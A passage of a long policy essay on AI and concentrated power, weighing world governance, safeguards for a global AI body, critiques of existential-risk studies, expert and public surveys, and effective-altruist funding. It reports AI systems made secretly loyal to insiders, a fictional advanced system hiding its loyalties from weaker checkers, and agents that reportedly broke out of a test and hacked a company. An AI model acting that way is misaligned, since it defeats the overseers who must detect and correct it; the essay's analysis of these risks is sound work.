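AI might solve the dictator's problem more directly. If AI systems did most of the governing, few officials would be left to lose faith, and a ruler could train the systems to keep the same aims after the ruler died. AI could also undermine Kant's reason for thinking that a world despotism would collapse. In his account, laws lose force over distance because distant officials have to apply them, but copies of one AI system could apply the same law everywhere.

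None of these routes to power requires a world authority. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented story set between 2029 and 2035. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. A company called Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give the combined company 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's models predict economic collapse and the attempt fails. By the end, the executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

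The story shows why counting votes on a board can be misleading, since whoever supplies the board's information may have more influence than the member with the most votes. A global board could have the same problem, but the story is fiction, so it can't show how likely any of this is.

| Route to power | Where it could happen without a global authority | What a global authority might change |
|---|---|---|
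| Company insiders make AI secretly loyal to them | At any leading developer | Inspectors could look for hidden loyalties, but a single world developer would have no rival able to check its work |
| Officers or hackers take over military AI | In any country that automates its forces | Little, unless the authority had forces of its own |
| Leaders use AI to crush their opponents | In any country, including a democracy that elected such a leader | Other members could put pressure on the leader, unless that leader's country dominated the authority |

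An agency with inspectors might therefore reduce the danger from companies without much changing the other dangers. A sole developer with control over military AI would be far more dangerous, because one successful plot could be enough to establish a tyranny.

### Would people accept a world ruler out of fear?

Free countries would have to hand over a great deal of power before any of this could happen worldwide. Peter Thiel, co-founder of the surveillance and data company Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe could persuade them. In the Hoover Institution's October 2024 interview *Apocalypse Now*, the host read out Bostrom's call for effective global governance. Thiel replied that the atomic-age slogan "one world or none" poses the same choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Apocalypse Now*. He thinks the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian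 prophecy, would come to power by talking about Armageddon constantly and promising "peace and safety", as Seen & Unseen's *Peter Thiel and Antichrist* reports.

According to Reason (2025), Thiel has since said in private lectures that Bostrom, Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. That misdescribes Bostrom, who thinks a halt to technological development would be a catastrophe. Thiel and Sam Wolfe returned to the subject in "The Pope and the Antichrist", an essay in First Things (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that their Antichrist is a kindly administrator, and that the activists who help him are naive rather than wicked.

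The argument works without the theology. If people believe the alternative is extinction, almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile, so they stop bargaining over the terms. The ruler might be sincere and popular, so voters watching for a villain wouldn't see one. The Catholic Herald (2026) adds that new technology keeps creating new centres of power, so a government that stopped it would also stop the process that keeps power divided. Caplan shares the basic worry and thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that a grave danger requires great sacrifices.

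This is a believable account of how free people might give up their freedom, but it doesn't show whether a particular danger is real. Someone who dismissed every warning for fear of tyranny would be helpless against a real danger. The step about technology is also weaker for AI than for most inventions, because AI could give nearly all the new power to whoever is already ahead. And so far, fear of AI has led the world's governments to set up a scientific panel and hold some talks, which is far short of forming a world state.

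Critics have mostly attacked Thiel's motives. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, and that his company Palantir depends on light regulation of surveillance. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* makes a similar charge, and a writer in Arc concludes that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Thiel. Thiel's interests are a good reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't make it false, and officials who want more power have interests too. It is more awkward for Thiel that Palantir sells governments the surveillance tools a world tyrant would need.

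Lichtenberg's better objection is that the religious language ends the discussion, because someone who thinks regulators are serving the Antichrist has no reason to ask whether a particular rule is any good. In an earlier article, *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (2026), Lichtenberg also points out that elected national governments carry out the Paris climate agreement, and voters can remove them. That is a good answer about Paris, but it would be a poor one about a treaty like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, under which most countries would have to obey a council they didn't sit on.

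Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a secular argument that overlaps with Thiel's. He regards AGI as a myth and claims that belief in it invites authoritarian policy. It could do so because anyone who expects a machine able to overpower humanity will want governments to control the computers that might run it. The draft treaty would even make it illegal to publish some research. Mueller's premise looks much weaker now that AI has had major successes in mathematics and does a lot of the work of building new AI. But his warning about policy doesn't depend on that premise, because the temptation to seize control of AGI will be stronger if it is real.

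### Restraint without a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), argues that countries don't have to choose between anarchy and a world government. People are in danger if either their neighbours or their rulers are unrestrained. He proposes that states bind one another, so that none can freely use its most dangerous weapons and no ruler stands above them all. His main historical model is the United States before the Civil War. Its states gave up the right to fight each other or make their own treaties, but they kept their militias, and the federal army was small.

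The superpowers did something similar under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors watched those of a plant in Utah, with no world body in charge.

This approach is attractive because it has no headquarters for a would-be tyrant to capture. But it depends on the members being roughly equal. If one country moved far enough ahead in AI, the others could no longer restrain it. The American union also broke down in 1861, and the war that followed left the central government much stronger. Deudney's approach therefore suits the present, when several countries and companies are fairly close in AI, better than a world in which one of them has already won.

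### Safeguards for a global body

If states create a central body, they can divide its powers, so that one group writes the rules while others inspect sites, judge violations and control the money. Kant thought a good constitution could govern even "a race of devils", provided they were intelligent, because their selfish aims would hold each other in check. Dividing power makes it harder for one faction to take over from within, but it offers little protection if the factions share the same aims or all take advice from the same AI. Inspectors and judges should therefore use AI from different developers, which would be impossible if the world had only one developer.

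Divided powers might also fail to stop a fast takeover. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes Hadshar as doubting that checks and balances which evolved to work at human speeds will still work at AI speeds. A court that takes two years to reach a verdict can't stop a plot that takes two weeks, so the people who control the data centres would need authority to suspend the body's AI systems before the court rules.

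A narrow mandate guards against the slow growth that Caplan described. Members could list everything the body may do and let national courts ignore any order outside that list. The wording would need care, because a power to count chips has fairly clear limits, while a power to prevent "dangerous uses of AI" could come to cover almost anything. Even a precise power can grow as the world changes. Permission to switch off data centres gives the body little power while people mostly use them to answer questions, but much more once banks and hospitals depend on them. In an emergency, frightened members might also vote to widen the mandate, as Thiel fears.

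Expiry dates stop a body from lasting longer than the danger that justified it, but they have a mixed record against people determined to keep power. Roman dictators traditionally had six months to deal with a crisis, until Sulla and then Caesar held the office without that limit. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was meant to last four years, but a Nazi parliament renewed it in 1937. So the body must not be able to appoint or threaten the people who vote on its renewal.

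Having the authority's powers lapse unless a large majority votes to keep them also helps, but a few governments could then end the controls while the danger remained. This risk is easier to accept for an inspectorate than for a sole developer of AGI, because somebody would still have the AI after the developer closed.

Rights of exit let members leave a body that becomes tyrannical, and preserve the outside world that Caplan thinks free people need. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people couldn't "vote with their feet" against a world government. If the body governed only one technology, people could still move between countries with different laws on everything else. Caplan argues that governments treat people better when they have to compete for them.

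A formal right to leave can be worthless in practice, however. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede, but none could safely use it until the state was falling apart. Allowing countries to leave is also risky when the body controls dangerous technology, because the first to go may be the one that wants to build the forbidden system. The draft AI treaty's harsh terms for leaving would help deter a country that wanted to cheat, but they would also discourage one that wanted to leave because the council had become oppressive.

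Some safeguards concern the AI itself. 80,000 Hours suggests checking systems for secret loyalties, monitoring how companies use their most obedient models internally, and requiring several independent people to approve any extreme action by military AI. These measures directly address coups and company plots, but they could fail if the most advanced system hid its loyalties too well for weaker systems to find, as happens in Hadshar's story. Hadshar also warns that people in authority could remove the safeguards once they became inconvenient. A global body should therefore let member states test its systems themselves, rather than rely on its own staff to report problems.

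The body could also do without an army. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have never had one, so nobody has had much to gain by taking over their agencies. Members would have to enforce decisions with their own forces, and a dominant member could still use the body's name to justify what it already wanted to do. Enforcement would often be weak, as it was against Syria and North Korea. For most violations, weak enforcement is better than creating a force that no country could resist. The choice is much harder if a single violation could kill billions of people, because members might not get a second chance to respond.

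## Who should decide which risks come first?

Before states give a world body the power to prevent catastrophes, somebody has to decide which catastrophes matter most and what people should give up to avoid them. A small academic field called existential risk studies has done much of this work, and two of its members, Cremer and Kemp, think it has done it badly. In *Democratising Risk* (2024, first released in 2021), they argue that the field relies on values most people don't share, and that its policy recommendations should need the approval of ordinary citizens.

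### Values hidden in a definition

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the view that people becoming something beyond human has great value), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing) and a strong form of longtermism. They trace it to Bostrom's early papers but don't claim that every writer in the field accepts all of it.

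These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest control over nature that physics allows. Suppose people live fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but never invent much more. That would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

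Toby Ord's later definition refers to the destruction of humanity's "potential" and leaves open what that potential is. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then work out its potential in a "Long Reflection". But nobody can list the threats to our potential without some idea of what it is, so the definition still depends on values, and they are harder to see. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's version is at least more honest, because readers can see its values and reject them.

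They propose studying the chances of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. That works well for asteroids and pandemics, but less well for a permanent world dictatorship, because nobody can call a regime a catastrophe without saying what is wrong with it.

Cremer and Kemp also object to who makes these judgements. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular views can be right, but a group of similar people will tend to miss the same things, and everyone else will share the consequences.

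One of those consequences could be a harmful response to a real danger. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to take powers they then keep. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments that were already coping badly may have used more powers.

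Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field rarely asks how to stop dangerous technologies altogether. This criticism is now dated, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence. The draft also raises a problem for their argument, because a worldwide ban needs inspectors, registers and punishments, which are the kind of central powers they distrust.

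They propose recruiting people with different values and backgrounds, stating assumptions openly, borrowing methods from climate science and disaster research, and putting policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. They cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. In Hong and Page's model, though, everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. The result may therefore help people estimate how likely an accident is, but it does little to settle what sort of future they should want.

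### How effective altruists received the paper

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer says that the paper written with Kemp went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that the two lost friends and collaborators over it. Some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, mostly for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether that fear was justified.

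MacAskill replied that he was sorry they had gone through this, and offered to help fund serious criticism of the movement's ideas. A grantmaker wrote that the paper wouldn't count against its authors, and another commenter said that whoever had warned them about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These replies don't contradict Cremer's account, because researchers can censor themselves to avoid a penalty that nobody intends to impose, especially when a few donors pay for most of the field.

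Other readers thought the paper covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them. One complained that it ignored the difficulty of representing future generations in a democracy. That is a real gap, since people who aren't born yet can't vote or sit in an assembly, but a panel of experts would have the same problem. The same reader thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Several others objected, and one called this a "dictatorial responsibility". Someone would have to decide which arguments were wrong, and the paper's main criticism is that too few people make such decisions.

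The sharpest dispute was about Bostrom's vulnerable world paper. Cremer and Kemp say it "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance, which they call his "preferred solution". Their critics replied, correctly, that in the paper he recommends such surveillance only on the assumption that his hypothesis is true, and that he discusses how it could go wrong.

Defenders of Cremer and Kemp answered that what matters is how people read Bostrom. He published in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications, and ended a popular article by addressing readers who might be able to influence policing or global governance. Their warning about how governments might use the idea is fair, but critics who leave out the condition Bostrom attached to his argument make people more likely to misread him.

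### Does AGI crowd out present harms?

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. In its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think AGI and superintelligence get far too much attention and money. They would rather concentrate on harms such as discrimination, election misinformation, the treatment of workers who train AI, and the effects of data centres on people living nearby.

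Some critics argue that treating AGI as inevitable replaces the question of what kinds of AI people want with the question of how to make superintelligence safe. They add that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because their profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't. This criticism may fit voluntary safety research, but it fits the draft treaty poorly, because the treaty would have stopped the leading companies' most advanced work at once.

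The critics' best argument is that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate against any serious threat. Longtermists may overlook this route to catastrophe because it is hard to model. If the route is real, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to protect rights today.

Loi and colleagues also say that longtermism is designed to override present concerns, and that this prevents real dialogue between the two sides. This criticism applies to Bostrom's reasoning about future lives, but not to Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis.

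Whether work on AI's existential risks and work on its immediate harms take resources from each other is a factual question, and the answer may differ for attention, laws, money and staff. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this for attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

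The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this effect disappeared in the next, larger experiment.

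A result based on five headlines can't show what years of news coverage might do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the result doesn't show how institutions divide their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

On laws, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction has turned politicians away from current harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, came months after leading AI scientists had warned of extinction but still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British AI summit that began two days after the order better supports AlgorithmWatch's view, because three of the summit's four round tables on risk covered subjects linked to existential risk.

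Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. But ten other foundations have since promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in areas such as democracy, education and jobs, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. By May 2026 this initiative had announced only just over $18 million in grants, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026). Nobody knows what the foundations would have given if no one had worried about extinction, but the pledge shows that the two causes don't depend on one fixed sum of money.

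The evidence on staff is mixed. Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. The two fields look more equal in universities and at conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword. About 45% dealt only with safety and 46% only with ethics, which focuses on present harms.

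More than four in five collaborations stayed within one field, so a new safety grant probably doesn't take many researchers away from ethics. But half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the split is less complete than the collaborations alone would indicate. Competition between the fields seems most likely where the number of places is fixed, such as at a summit or on a company's research team.

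### What 272 experts could agree on

Another way to set priorities is to ask a larger and more varied group of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

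The researchers emailed people from a database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached others through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The group was broader than the one Cremer and Kemp criticised, but 79% came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also be more worried than other experts.

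For most questions, participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. They spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming the world carried on as usual and once assuming it took practical, cost-effective precautions. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

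The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
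| Centralisation of power through AI | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the business-as-usual scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked about the combined risk and the individual risks probably overlap. Even so, the result suggests that their figures are more useful for comparing risks than for forecasting them. Estimates for 2030 in forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although a catastrophe in those tournaments could mean 800 million deaths.

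The experts agreed more about who was in danger than about which danger mattered most. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no such test for severity. Asked to name their three biggest concerns, just over a quarter of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer.

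A panel like this can tell governments which dangers deserve a closer look, but it can't authorise anyone to act on them, because its members represent nobody and some of their answers depend on values. The severity scale puts authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, which most longtermists would find bizarre. Saeri and colleagues admit that such comparisons are difficult and that the levels may not be equivalent. They also didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost.

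The results don't clearly favour a world authority either. The experts ranked centralisation of power near the top of the list, so a central body might reduce some of their biggest worries while adding to another. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable groups, but gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments. That supports Cremer and Kemp's view that people who bear a risk should have a say in how others manage it.

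### What the public thinks

Cremer and Kemp wrote the first version of their paper before ChatGPT came out. Concern about AI is now common. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since.

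Most Americans also think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February 2026, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said "too quickly". In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

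These polls show that effective altruists aren't the only people who worry about AI, but not that most people share the movement's priorities. Someone who fears losing a job and someone who fears extinction could both say that AI is moving too fast, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought the immediate harms were more likely. The polls also covered only Americans. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks the United States among the more pessimistic countries, and a world authority would need support in less pessimistic countries too.

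Support for regulation also doesn't imply agreement on who should regulate. In an earlier Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But voters were split on who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. None of these is an international body. Industry came first, although only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

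A worried public might not have a stable preference for any one institution. Suppose three equal-sized groups of voters all want something done.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | National law | Inspection agency | Single world project |
| B | Inspection agency | Single world project | National law |
| C | Single world project | National law | Inspection agency |

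Two-thirds of voters prefer a national law to an inspection agency, two-thirds prefer the agency to a single project, and two-thirds prefer the project to the law. Whichever option wins, most voters would rather have one of the others. If people vote on two options and then compare the winner with the third, whoever chooses the first pair also decides the result.

### Putting the question to citizens

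Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people would want if they had time to study a subject. Organisers choose members by lottery and adjust for things like age, sex and region so that the group resembles the population. The members spend several weekends hearing from experts and campaigners, discuss what they have heard, and vote on recommendations.

Ireland has the best-known success. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended much freer access to abortion than many politicians had expected, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Voters don't always follow an assembly's lead. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care. Another assembly had considered the subject, but the government hadn't used its wording. In British Columbia, an assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004. It won 58% in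 a referendum, just short of the 60% the government required, and only 39% in a second referendum four years later.

Governments can also ignore the results. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected some of them, and parliament weakened others.

Cremer and Kemp cite climate assemblies that recommended sweeping changes, and evidence that people often become more concerned when they study a subject together. This may be because they learn how serious it is, or because the organisers chose persuasive speakers. An assembly on AI would need opposing sides to choose its witnesses and agree on its questions. Otherwise, the organisers would become another small group deciding for everyone.

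A worldwide assembly is possible. In 2021 a Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world, mostly online, to discuss climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow. Governments had no duty to respond. If an assembly of that size allocated seats by population, about four members would be American. The United States would hold 52% of the votes in MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, so it would be unlikely to let such an assembly overrule it.

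A hundred people are also a small sample. If the world were evenly split on a question, chance alone could easily produce a vote of 58 to 42 either way. A narrow win therefore counts for less than a large majority or the assembly's reasons.

Polls are cheap and quick, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. Referendums have more authority, but they reduce a complicated plan to a yes-or-no question, and few voters will have read a treaty. Elected parliaments can make laws and are accountable to voters, though voters choose them for many reasons besides AI.

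An assembly would be most useful for questions about trade-offs. Its members can't work out how likely AI is to escape human control, but they could say whether they would accept a ban on some research, or foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, in return for a lower risk. Two assemblies could consider the same question separately, with different organisers and experts. If both reached the same answer by a wide margin, a parliament would have a good reason to take it seriously, but would still have to vote on it.

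## How much does money linked to effective altruism shape technology policy?

Politicians who vote on AI rely on other people to explain it, and donors linked to effective altruism have funded many of those people. Some critics say that a few billionaires have bought control of the debate this way. Others say that the donors have come to serve the interests of the AI companies.

### From a grant to a law

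A grant can affect a law even if the donor never asks for one. Suppose a foundation pays a university to set up an institute on AI and security. The institute publishes reports and trains young researchers, and one of them later takes a job with a senator who knows little about AI. The researcher suggests witnesses for a hearing and writes the first draft of a bill.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, later advised President Biden on technology and then became head of RAND, a large research organisation that works closely with the US government.

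Donors also pay for campaign groups, courses and careers advice. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) sends newcomers to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, and to the 80,000 Hours job board, which includes jobs with Coefficient Giving's grantees. It has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its own AI policy work in Washington.

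The longest-lasting influence may come from ideas. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff write that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute produced most of the early influential articles on the dangers of advanced AI, when a small group of private donors supported the field. Researchers and officials still use the institutes' terms, such as "alignment". Campos and Schiff call the field elite-led, unlike the campaigns on climate change and animal welfare, which presented their causes as social problems early on. Because the field was so small, the first donors probably got more influence for each dollar than anyone giving today, though nobody can show what the field would have looked like without them.

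Some funders favour specific policies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online guide for people seeking grants, his priorities include data-centre certification, off-switches, and committees that could veto AI projects. Other funders mostly pay for laboratory research that supports no particular law.

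### The size of the grants

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown about sixfold in two years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years.

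Coefficient Giving describes the AI total as covering technical safety, security and building the field, and gives no separate figure for policy. Much of it will pay for computing power and researchers' salaries, so the whole billion should not be counted as lobbying money. But some of the technical work also matters to policy. For example, officials who want to know how fast AI is improving often look at Epoch's figures.

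The money also moves quickly. A typical grant needs approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went through 12 days after the first conversation.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what each of eleven funders gives. Its 2025 figures add up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving provided $400 million, or a little over 70%. Coefficient Giving's share is still about 70% if its own lower figure of $351 million is used. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to roughly 56%, mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation are giving much more.

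These numbers are rough because many are the compiler's best guesses, some money appears in two rows where funders give to one another, and the list leaves out governments and companies. Still, a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turned down in 2025 had few other funders to apply to. Coefficient Giving's share should keep falling if new donors arrive, but researchers will have much more freedom only if those donors have different priorities.

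### Paid advisers in Washington

Congress has few technical experts of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and outside organisations have long paid for scientists to spend a year or two in its offices.

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains and places the fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had at least one Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics told Politico that the fellows might draw attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately.

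The story spread quickly among people who already distrusted Silicon Valley. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile blog post, presented it as proof that the network was creating policies to suit the technology industry, and criticised the fact that many of those involved belonged to several influence groups at once. Horizon says that it takes no side on policy and that fellows work for the offices that host them, not for its donors.

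Both accounts could be accurate. A fellow can follow a senator's instructions faithfully and still believe, after a year of training among people worried about extinction, that extinction is the main problem. The senator can ignore the fellow's advice, but may not know enough to see what it leaves out. Each office could easily improve the situation by saying publicly who pays its fellows.

Companies also sponsored fellows. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A congressional office could therefore get free help from fellows with either kind of sponsor.

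### Grants and motives

The criticism became much louder in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under-secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations that wanted tougher regulation. Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. eNCA reported that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.

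In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026) called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar is a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI to the US military. The administration has interests too. Forlini says the administration fears losing ground to China and worries that an AI slowdown would hurt the stock market.

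Critics are right that organisations linked to effective altruism have spent heavily on AI safety for years, and effective altruists don't deny it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement was now large enough that it was "actually really influencing the world". But these critics treat a varied movement as if it had one opinion. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former diplomat, replies that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone, and points to malaria prevention and campaigns for cheaper housing as more typical of the movement's work.

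If the aim was to calm the public, it seems to have failed. Forlini cites a Politico poll from around that time in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A movement with so few members could hardly have persuaded most of the country by itself, especially since AI agents broke out of a test and hacked a real company that summer.

The most detailed accusation came from the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. The events behind the allegation took place within a week in July. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack on the 21st. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill. On the 28th, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed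 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow down automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

Wang found real links between these people and the movement, but each has an ordinary explanation.

| Link that Wang documents | What it is supposed to suggest | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | Hedley acts for the movement's donors | The fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley became a director |
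| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | The same | Advising a grantee doesn't mean taking orders from its funder |
| Guidelight's Steven Adler gave to a political committee whose money comes largely from Anthropic, through another group | Adler and Anthropic work together | Two donors can support a cause without consulting each other |
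| Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's sources of campaign money and first among Obernolte's | Anthropic's money lies behind the bills | These rankings count gifts from a company's staff, and Obernolte's bill was a new version of an earlier one |

Helping to organise a letter is coordination in the everyday sense, and the letter openly named both non-profits. Wang would need evidence such as messages from before 21 July to show that anyone planned the campaign in advance. It is also hard to see how any planners could have known that OpenAI's agents would escape. More likely, people who already wanted a slowdown knew one another and reacted quickly when something alarming happened, as campaigners generally do.

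In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), who has worked on AGI for decades, makes a similar claim about Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September. Coxon's post about the danger of superintelligence reached more than a hundred million people within a day. Goertzel says that Coxon had belonged to a network of people with these fears before joining the industry, and that the network helped to publicise his resignation. This background matters because some reports made the resignation look like a sudden change of heart. But Goertzel accepts that the fear seems sincere, and Coxon left two months before he would have received shares in the company, a financial loss that makes attention-seeking a less likely motive.

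### Anthropic's new fortunes

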